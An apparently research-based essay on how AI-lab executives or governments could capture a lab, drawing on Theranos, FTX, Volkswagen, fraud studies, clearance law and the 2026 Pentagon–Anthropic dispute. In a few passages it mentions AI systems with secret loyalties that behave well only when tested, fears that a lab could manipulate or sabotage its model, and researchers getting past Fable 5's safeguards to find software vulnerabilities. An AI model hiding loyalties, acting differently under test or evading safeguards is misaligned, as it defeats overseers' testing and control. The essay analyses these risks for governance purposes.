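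Theranos began offering its tests in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013. According to Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* (2021), Holmes testified that she had not told Walgreens that Theranos used modified machines from other manufacturers because her lawyers considered the modifications a trade secret, which manufacturers such as Siemens could steal. She gave the same reason for not telling investors, Good Morning America reported.

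A small company that had found a way to run tiny samples on a Siemens machine would have had reason to keep its method secret. But the same secrecy kept Walgreens and investors from learning how little of the testing Theranos's own device did. Several investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe the device did all of the testing.

Theranos also actively deceived outsiders. When important guests visited, it put them in a room with one of its devices, which appeared to be analysing their blood. The device was actually running a "null protocol" that did no analysis, and staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes also put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about her device, although those companies had not validated the device or authorised the use of their logos.

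### The people who should have checked

Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories, visited Theranos in December 2013. They toured a section with conventional instruments but never saw the Edisons, according to The Verge (2015), which was summarising a Wall Street Journal report. Theranos told employees in another section, called Normandy, not to enter or leave during the visit. CMS confirmed to The Verge that it had not inspected the company's own technology. No federal official examined it until the Food and Drug Administration made a surprise inspection in August 2015, nearly two years after the launch at Walgreens.

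Even Theranos's laboratory directors knew little about the Edison, the company's blood-testing device. Before a CMS inspection, Sunil Dhawan signed reports vouching for tests although he had not yet seen the Edison run one, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's summary of his testimony, *Sunil Dhawan*. Another director, Lynette Sawyer, worked off site and testified that she was dissatisfied with the information she received.

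The board was distinguished but had no independent way to check what Holmes told it. Its members included George Shultz, a former secretary of state and Tyler's grandfather, and two retired officers, Admiral Gary Roughead and General James Mattis. Roughead said in a deposition quoted by MedCity News that he lacked the information to tell whether claims about the technology were true. Mattis, who had invested about $85,000 of his own money, testified that Holmes was at first his main source of information. He did not recall hearing that most tests relied on other companies' equipment, according to the archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts*.

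Secrecy was only part of the problem. Mattis had no scientific or laboratory training, and a director with that training might have insisted on seeing the Edison's results. Holmes also held almost all the voting rights, according to John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, so the board could hardly have overruled her.

### How the secret got out

Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, joined Theranos in October 2013 and left about six months later. She had refused to run a hepatitis C sample on the Edison, and Balwani had challenged her qualifications and told her to process samples without question. She later reported her concerns to CMS. Tyler Shultz contacted New York regulators under an alias and became a key source for Carreyrou, who credits the whistleblowers with making his investigation possible, according to Dark Daily.

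Theranos treated both employees, Cheung and Shultz, as leakers. A law firm's letter accused Cheung of disclosing "trade secrets and other confidential information without authorization", and the company paid private investigators $150,000 for a project named after the two employees, as Good Morning America's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation* reported. Holmes declined Carreyrou's interview requests for more than five months, according to The Wall Street Journal, which published his first article in October 2015.

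CMS also inspected the laboratory unannounced late that year. This time its inspectors examined tests run on the Edison and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, found the Edison unsuitable for clinical use, and Theranos voided 50,000 to 60,000 of its results, according to the archive's *Kingshuk Das*.

Cheung could tell something was wrong from watching a machine repeatedly fail, without needing to know the whole scheme. The archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts* records that she admitted under cross-examination that she mostly ran experiments and compiled data for others to analyse, and that she was unfamiliar with several regulatory standards. Even so, patients kept receiving unreliable results for well over a year after she left.

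Juries convicted both executives in 2022. Holmes's jury found her guilty of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud against investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Balwani's jury convicted him on all twelve counts, covering investors and patients, CBS News reported. He received a sentence of nearly 13 years, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear his appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. The appeals court upheld an order that the two repay $452 million.

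Holmes was sentenced to 11 years and three months. She has asked for clemency (Munis, *Trump has granted clemency to several high-profile white-collar fraudsters*, 2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 and to be released on February 22, 2030 (WPXI, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027*, 2026).

### FTX and Volkswagen

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, needed even fewer people to keep its secret. Exchanges like FTX automatically close a customer's positions when losses threaten to exceed the collateral. In 2019 FTX's programmers added an exemption for Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Alameda's balance could go below zero, and its credit limit eventually reached $65 billion, so it could spend money that belonged to FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried told the public that Alameda's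 account was like everyone else's.

Bankman-Fried, two senior engineers and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, understood the arrangement, but most of FTX's staff, investors and customers did not know about it. The arrangement collapsed in November 2022, after the news site CoinDesk described a private Alameda balance sheet that consisted largely of a token FTX had created. A rival exchange announced it would sell its holdings of the token, and customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX no longer had. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article. Ellison and the two engineers pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried, who received a 25-year sentence in 2024.

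Volkswagen used software in about 11 million diesel vehicles to cheat on emissions tests. The software could recognise laboratory test conditions and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers and managers who worked on the engines knew about the software, but how much the top executives knew, and when, is disputed. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned in September 2015 and denied wrongdoing.

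Outsiders exposed Volkswagen by testing its cars on ordinary roads. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars' emissions with portable equipment and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year, until an employee defied instructions and told Californian officials in August 2015 that the cars behaved differently during tests. American regulators had also threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models.

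Of the three cases, FTX most resembles what Forethought fears at an AI lab, which is a control that applies to everyone except the chief executive. Volkswagen is more like an AI system with a secret loyalty that behaves well when tested. No board found the problem in either case.

### How much fraud stays hidden?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many frauds go undiscovered by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies were using Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's other clients much more closely than they did other companies. The economists compared how often frauds that began before the end of November 2001 were discovered in each group.

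If fraud is equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former clients caught equals the normal chance of discovery divided by the chance for former clients. The chance for former clients cannot be more than 1, so the normal chance cannot be higher than this ratio. The best estimate of the ratio was 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. On this estimate, at least two-thirds of frauds stay hidden in normal times.

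Using that figure, the economists calculated that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting studies support. The ratio also ranges from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on how misconduct is measured. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies almost always settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. *Fraud Power Laws*, a later accounting study, cites estimates that between 10 and 22 per cent of firms misreport their finances each year, a similar or higher rate.

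In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), the same three economists studied who exposes frauds. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed dismissed cases, settlements below $3 million and others that did not look like fraud by management. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first exposed the problem. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, the media in 13 per cent, non-financial regulators in another 13 per cent and auditors in 10 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, accounted for only 7 per cent.

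Employees may have exposed more frauds than were credited to them, because some newspaper stories could have started with an employee's secret tip. Many employees have good reason to keep quiet. Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed. Money seems to encourage employees to speak up. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

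One of the study's results is evidence against the idea that secrecy protects the largest schemes. Access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. Outsiders apparently find ways to investigate when enough is at stake. But the companies in the study published accounts and had publicly traded shares, which gave outsiders information they could use. Theranos was private, so it would not have been in the sample.

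### Most secrets hide nothing wrong

Neither study tested whether secretive companies are more likely to commit fraud. Drug companies keep unpatented compounds secret, and manufacturers keep their processes secret, usually without hiding any wrongdoing. Theranos, FTX and Volkswagen were chosen because they went wrong, so they are a poor basis for judging secrecy in general.

Secrecy alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 companies hide serious wrongdoing. All 100 keep their departments apart, and so do half of the 900 honest companies. Of the 550 companies with separated departments, 100 are dishonest, or 18 per cent. That is higher than the 10 per cent among all companies, but most of the secretive companies are still honest.

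The known cases are also biased towards concealment that failed. Theranos sold tests that patients could repeat at another laboratory, FTX ran out of its customers' money, and anyone with the right equipment could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust. A scheme that left no such physical or financial traces might never be discovered. The three cases show how executives can exploit secrecy, but they cannot be used to estimate how often executives do so or get away with it.

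### What confidentiality agreements cannot forbid

American law limits how far a company can use secrecy against its own staff. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a lawsuit if they file it under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements or lose the right to claim certain extra damages from the employee. Cheung could not rely on the act when she received the law firm's letter, because Congress did not pass it until the following year.

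The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act even if the threat never silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from talking to the SEC.

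Both protections have large gaps. The trade-secret immunity does not cover an employee who gives a secret to a journalist or an outside AI evaluator. It also does not cover a report about something dangerous but legal, and keeping a powerful model for a group of six may well be legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, even when no law has been broken.

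OpenAI's former exit agreements show how a company can discourage criticism without mentioning trade secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who left that year, refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take that equity away.

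OpenAI withdrew the terms within days, told former employees it would not enforce their promises, and said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. That July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

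A promise not to criticise a company makes it riskier for employees to tell the public that its leaders are careless. The promise adds little protection against spies, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers the company's methods. An employee may also obey a term that no court would enforce, since the only way to be sure it is unenforceable is to break it and risk a lawsuit.

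### How AI labs compare

Like Theranos, AI labs have a believable reason to keep secrets. Theirs is much stronger, because foreign states have motives to steal from them, and a director or inspector would find it hard to dispute. A lab's directors may also depend on executives for nearly everything they know about an unreleased model. Leak investigators who report to executives can end up taking part in a cover-up, as Uber's security chief did when he hid a data breach in 2016.

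A lab would find it much harder to fake a product as Theranos did, because millions of people use the public models and researchers can test claims about them within hours of a release. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public since November 2026, so it faces the investors, analysts and shareholder lawsuits that help expose fraud at public companies.

But insider capture would involve hiding a model that works. Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model the lab never releases, and the lab's leaders might use that model without losing money or giving customers a reason to complain. A nurse who doubted a Theranos result could send a second sample to another laboratory, but a board member who doubts what the chief executive is doing with an internal model has to ask someone inside the company.

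## Does defence against states put the government in control?

A board that doubts its chief executive could turn to the government, since officials can demand documents and prosecute people who lie to them. Labs may also need the government's help to keep out the most capable foreign spies. But officials with authority over a lab can capture it too, and a lab that depends on them for its defence will find it hard to refuse their requests.

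### Could a lab manage alone?

RAND expected labs to need government help to reach SL5, the top of its scale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects companies to need it towards the top of SL4 as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write more cautiously about algorithmic insights, saying that some measures at the two highest levels "might require government support and years of preparation".

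A company can pay for most of the equipment these levels require, but it cannot lawfully tap a foreign agency's communications, arrest a spy or threaten another state with retaliation.

Deciding what SL5 involves is easier outside government. More than 50 participants, including decision-makers at labs, national security leaders and chip suppliers, are working on a standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version in May as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want rules for AI data centres that reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible and can be updated. But a written standard doesn't prove that a private company can meet it, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a think-tank proposal, calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

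The US government also wants a larger role. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memo directing agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

### Five kinds of help

| Help | What a lab can buy or build | What only a government can add | Lever it gives officials |
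|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Commercial reports on hacking groups | Intercepted messages, informants' reports | Choosing whom to warn, and about what |
| Vetting | Background checks | Searches of intelligence files, clearances | Deciding who may do the work |
| Secure facilities | Guards, shielded rooms, isolated networks | Approval to hold classified information, military protection | Withdrawing approval or closing the gate |
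| Counterintelligence | Investigators, monitoring of its own systems | Wiretaps, searches, arrests | Reading staff communications, choosing suspects |
| Test attacks | Tests by security companies | Teams with a state's secret hacking tools | Knowing how to break in |

Threat intelligence gives officials the least power, because a lab that stops receiving warnings can carry on working. IAPS's *After Mythos*, another think-tank proposal, recommends that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, extend its industry partnerships to frontier labs for voluntary threat detection. The danger is inside the company, where a chief executive who receives a classified warning can tell the directors that access must be restricted and that the reason is secret. So at least one independent director would also need to be able to read the warning.

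Counterintelligence is harder to replace. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the executive conference room themselves, but only the FBI could arrest the engineer. A judge has to approve a wiretap or a search, which limits what investigators can do. Even so, an investigation into a suspected spy can easily identify an employee who has been talking to a journalist.

Labs can already buy test attacks. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for the most demanding tests second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, though some of the authors sell such tests. A government team could imitate a hostile state more realistically, but it would also leave with a list of the lab's weaknesses, and the NSA's work includes breaking into computers. The lab can reduce the risk that the list is used against it by fixing the weaknesses quickly and hiring a different team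 to check the repairs.

### Who grants a clearance

A lab can get security clearances only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it, on the grounds that it needs classified information for a contract. The company then receives a facility clearance, and the employees who need access receive personal ones. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles this for most defence contractors. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

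Under the rules, a company's most senior manager must hold a clearance at the same level as the facility's. If officials withdraw that person's clearance, the company may have to choose between its chief executive and its classified work. Few other security measures constrain a chief executive as firmly, but the board, the staff and the public can't overrule the officials who make this decision.

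The courts can do little about it either, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, a clearance because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgement of Egan was right. The majority reasoned that deciding on a clearance means predicting how someone will behave, which the executive branch is best placed to do. It added that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials should resolve doubtful cases by refusing.

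*Egan* left some room for review. The Court said Congress could provide for more, and later that year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed a dismissed employee of the Central Intelligence Agency to bring constitutional claims. Such claims are hard to win. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an FBI agent who had lost his clearance after failing polygraph tests brought a constitutional challenge and was unsuccessful. Employees of defence contractors can usually get a hearing, but the administrative judge who conducts it works for the Pentagon.

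### What happened to Oppenheimer

In 1943 Groves ordered the Army to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer despite reports of his Communist associations. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, later took over the Manhattan Project's work, and Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised it. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance.

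A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not read. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed, four to one, on June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. They dropped the hydrogen-bomb argument and cited his associations and defects in his character.

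Oppenheimer's opponents had some evidence. He admitted that he had lied to wartime security officers about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known most of the story since the 1940s, when they needed him. In 2022, 55 years after his death, US energy secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision to revoke his security clearance because the process had been flawed.

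### Foreign staff and critics

The executive order that governs security clearances normally limits them to US citizens, though non-citizens may receive limited access when an agency needs a particular skill. Reviewers also consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant through relatives abroad. A lab that required clearances for work on its strongest models would therefore exclude many of its researchers, for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. That would leave fewer people who could notice misconduct, and those who remained would need the government's approval to keep their jobs.

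Federal law prohibits agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful report to an inspector general or to Congress. It does not protect an employee who criticises the government in public. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. A lab whose most important staff all held clearances would have far more to lose from employing a critic.

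### Who should run the project?

Some people would accept this much government power, or want more. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs' core researchers working together at a secure site. The labs might remain companies, like defence contractors. He thought a private chief executive should not command a superintelligence, and that an elected government with courts and a military chain of command would be safer.

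Forethought argues against a single Western project out of the same fear of unchecked power. After a merger, a president who wanted to misuse AI would need to control only one organisation. Constitutional checks do not help much if Congress and the courts don't know what the project has built, as the Manhattan Project showed.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make centralisation less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is wise. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or block new training runs. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves. Employees could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel that has to resolve them, and a representative would keep the employees anonymous. A planning division would prepare responses to several emergencies, including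 an internal power grab.

For urgent warnings she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. As of 1979, any official could write a warning, but only the NSA could send it to its final destination. An AI project that copied this part of the design would recreate the problem Szilard had with his petition, because whoever controlled the channel could hold back a message.

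Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and several allied governments, led by the United States. It would begin with a pilot project, grow as it produced results and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He argues that it would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. Allied officials inside the project could object to misuse that an American president wanted to hide. But they would also give foreign spies more people to recruit. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with an allied delegation.

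| Proposal | Who could most easily capture it | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's government project | The president and a few officials | Congress and the courts, if they learn enough |
| Centralised project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards | The president, if he or she can replace the board | The board, and staff who can trigger a pause |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The American government, as its leader | Allied governments, if they have enough access and can withdraw |
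| Private labs under security standards | Each lab's executives, and officials who enforce the standards | Boards, rival labs, courts and regulators |

Private development leaves the most people able to resist, but they are useful only if they know what is happening inside the labs. This is one reason to require outside auditors, as the White House accord of September 2026 does. Private development also offers the least protection against a foreign state, unless the labs accept help.

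### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to make Anthropic give up limits on how officials could use its model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance while those terms were in place, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

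That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later observed that he was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

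Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

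The government had a serious argument. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control over military operations belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that it creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Officials also feared sabotage, which resembles the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about.

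There was little evidence that Anthropic would do this. The district court found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic could put something harmful into a later model, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Those tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty, though that is true of every supplier's models. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

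Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the procurement statute Hegseth had cited. The judge wrote that national security does not entitle the government to punish and retaliate against its critics.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical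 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and prevent contractors from using it in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

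Anthropic has so far held to its two limits despite the pressure, but its refusal has not kept AI from the Pentagon. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Competition between labs protects a company's freedom to refuse, while also making the refusal easier for the government to get around.

The limits were also weaker than the dispute suggests, because they existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Officials who wanted to misuse the model in secret could have signed the contract and ignored it. The Pentagon's demand for different terms at least let the public know what the two sides disagreed about.

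### An order that worked the same day

The government's most effective tool in 2026 was export control. On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not specify the government's concern. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it turned both models off for every customer that day.

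Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

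Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models, assign staff to work alongside government testers and provide computing power for their research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, so the order may not have led to all of them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concern about foreign nationals.

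Anthropic spent months in court fighting the Pentagon's ban, which took away customers. It complied within hours with the export order, which took away its permission to let people use the product. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

An executive order of June 2 created a gentler arrangement. Labs can volunteer their models for a review in which the NSA has a classified role. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* notes that taking part does not yet affect a lab's eligibility for government contracts or export approvals. If Congress tied that eligibility to participation, a lab could hardly decline the review.

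### Help without command

A lab stays in control if it can stop accepting a given kind of government help and still train and run its models. Threat warnings, published security standards and test attacks all meet this condition, provided that the board receives the warnings and test results directly. So does a secure building that the lab owns and guards itself, even if officials must approve the rooms used for classified contracts. A base on government land with military guards does not meet the condition. Criminal investigations are outside the lab's control anyway, and judges supervise their most intrusive methods.

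A lab can stay independent of the government only if few of its people need security clearances. A small group, including an independent director and a safety reviewer whom the chief executive did not choose, could handle classified warnings and contracts. Everyone else could work on the strongest models without a clearance, after some other form of vetting.

American nuclear power plants already use such a system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules and the FBI supplies criminal records, but the plant's operator decides who may enter sensitive areas without an escort. Foreign nationals can qualify, and an employee who is refused can ask for a review. Intelligence agencies could also warn AI labs when an applicant appears in their files, and Congress could require the agencies to give their reasons to an independent judge.

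This vetting would probably stop fewer spies than full clearances, and SL5 may be impossible to reach without more government control than a lab can safely accept. If the company decides who passes, the power to exclude people also moves to the company, and a chief executive could use it to get rid of a critic unless the people who run the vetting can refuse.

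## Can a lab's security team police its own leadership?

The people who run a lab's vetting, monitoring and leak investigations can restrain a chief executive only if they can refuse an order and keep their jobs. At most companies, the chief executive or someone who reports to them hires the security staff, sets their budget and can fire them. Security staff can also search employees' messages and trace leaks, which an executive could use to silence critics.

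In 2016 an anonymous letter to the board of Barclays, a British bank, criticised an executive whom the chief executive, Jes Staley, had recently recruited. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. He stopped when colleagues told him this was improper, then asked again some weeks later, mistakenly believing he now had permission. The team got help from an American law-enforcement agency but did not identify the author. The board investigated after an employee reported the search in early 2017. British regulators fined Staley £642,430, and he kept his job.

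### Whom do security chiefs answer to?

Labs publish little about whom their security chiefs report to day to day, but more is known about their boards. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's leaders (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024). OpenAI also gave seats to its head of security, Matt Knight, and four other senior employees. So the committee included the person whose decisions most needed checking and five people who worked for him.

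That September OpenAI turned it into a committee of directors without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee oversees both safety and security and can delay the release of a model. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. The committee evidently uses its power over releases. But the company's leadership briefs it on safety tests, so it may hear only management's version of a dispute unless its members question staff without management present.

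Since 2023 American securities rules have required listed companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity.

| Company | Board committee that oversees security | Who can replace the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Anthropic must describe its arrangements in its first annual report as a listed company | A trust designed to choose most directors, along with shareholders |
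| Google DeepMind | Audit and compliance committee of Alphabet, its parent company, as of 2024 | Shareholders, among whom Google's two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who holds about 60 per cent of the votes |

A committee can protect a security chief only if its own members are safe. At Meta, a director who sided with the security chief against Zuckerberg could lose their seat at the next election. OpenAI's directors have more formal protection, but when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board had to take him back within days.

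### Does anyone monitor the executives?

Companies that hold American security clearances, as Anthropic does, must run an insider-risk programme that covers everyone with a clearance, including the most senior manager. That manager also appoints the official who runs the programme. The rules partly offset this by requiring the company to report damaging information about any cleared employee to the government. An official who discovers that the chief executive is misusing classified information therefore has a legal duty to report it. The duty doesn't cover a chief executive's misuse of an ordinary commercial model.

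Outside classified work, each lab decides whom to watch. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy counted employees among the people who might steal model weights, but an amendment that May put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. These were, roughly, people who had or could get access to the systems that process the weights. The amendment came days before the company first applied the policy's security standard to a model. The exclusion covered many of the employees best placed to steal the weights, and it would also cover a chief executive who could demand access.

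When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, one of its new goals was to keep central records of its important development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. The search could catch an executive who orders a suspicious training run if the records include the executive's own actions and the alerts go to someone the executive cannot fire.

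Monitoring executives also creates a security risk. Their messages contain merger plans, legal advice and the company's most sensitive research, so an analyst who can read all of them becomes a valuable target for a spy. A lab could reduce the risk by automatically recording what executives do with models and weights, and opening their messages only when an independent director agrees.

### The security chief who hid a breach

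Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's security chief in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was already investigating the company over an earlier data breach, and Sullivan testified to it under oath in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again. They had copied the records of about 57 million passengers and drivers, and they wanted money.

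Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. In return they signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan kept the breach from the FTC and later misled Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about it. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

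Evidence at the trial indicated that Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, about the breach within hours of learning of it. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, and the judge asked why at the sentencing. An outside law firm brought the breach to light after Uber's board hired it to examine the security team's activities, as Bloomberg reported in November 2017. Sullivan's access to the top of the company had not exposed it.

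The conviction gives other security chiefs a personal reason to refuse to join a cover-up. That reason applies only where the law requires disclosure or someone is already investigating. A security chief who says nothing about an executive's private use of a powerful model may not have broken any law.

### The security chief who complained

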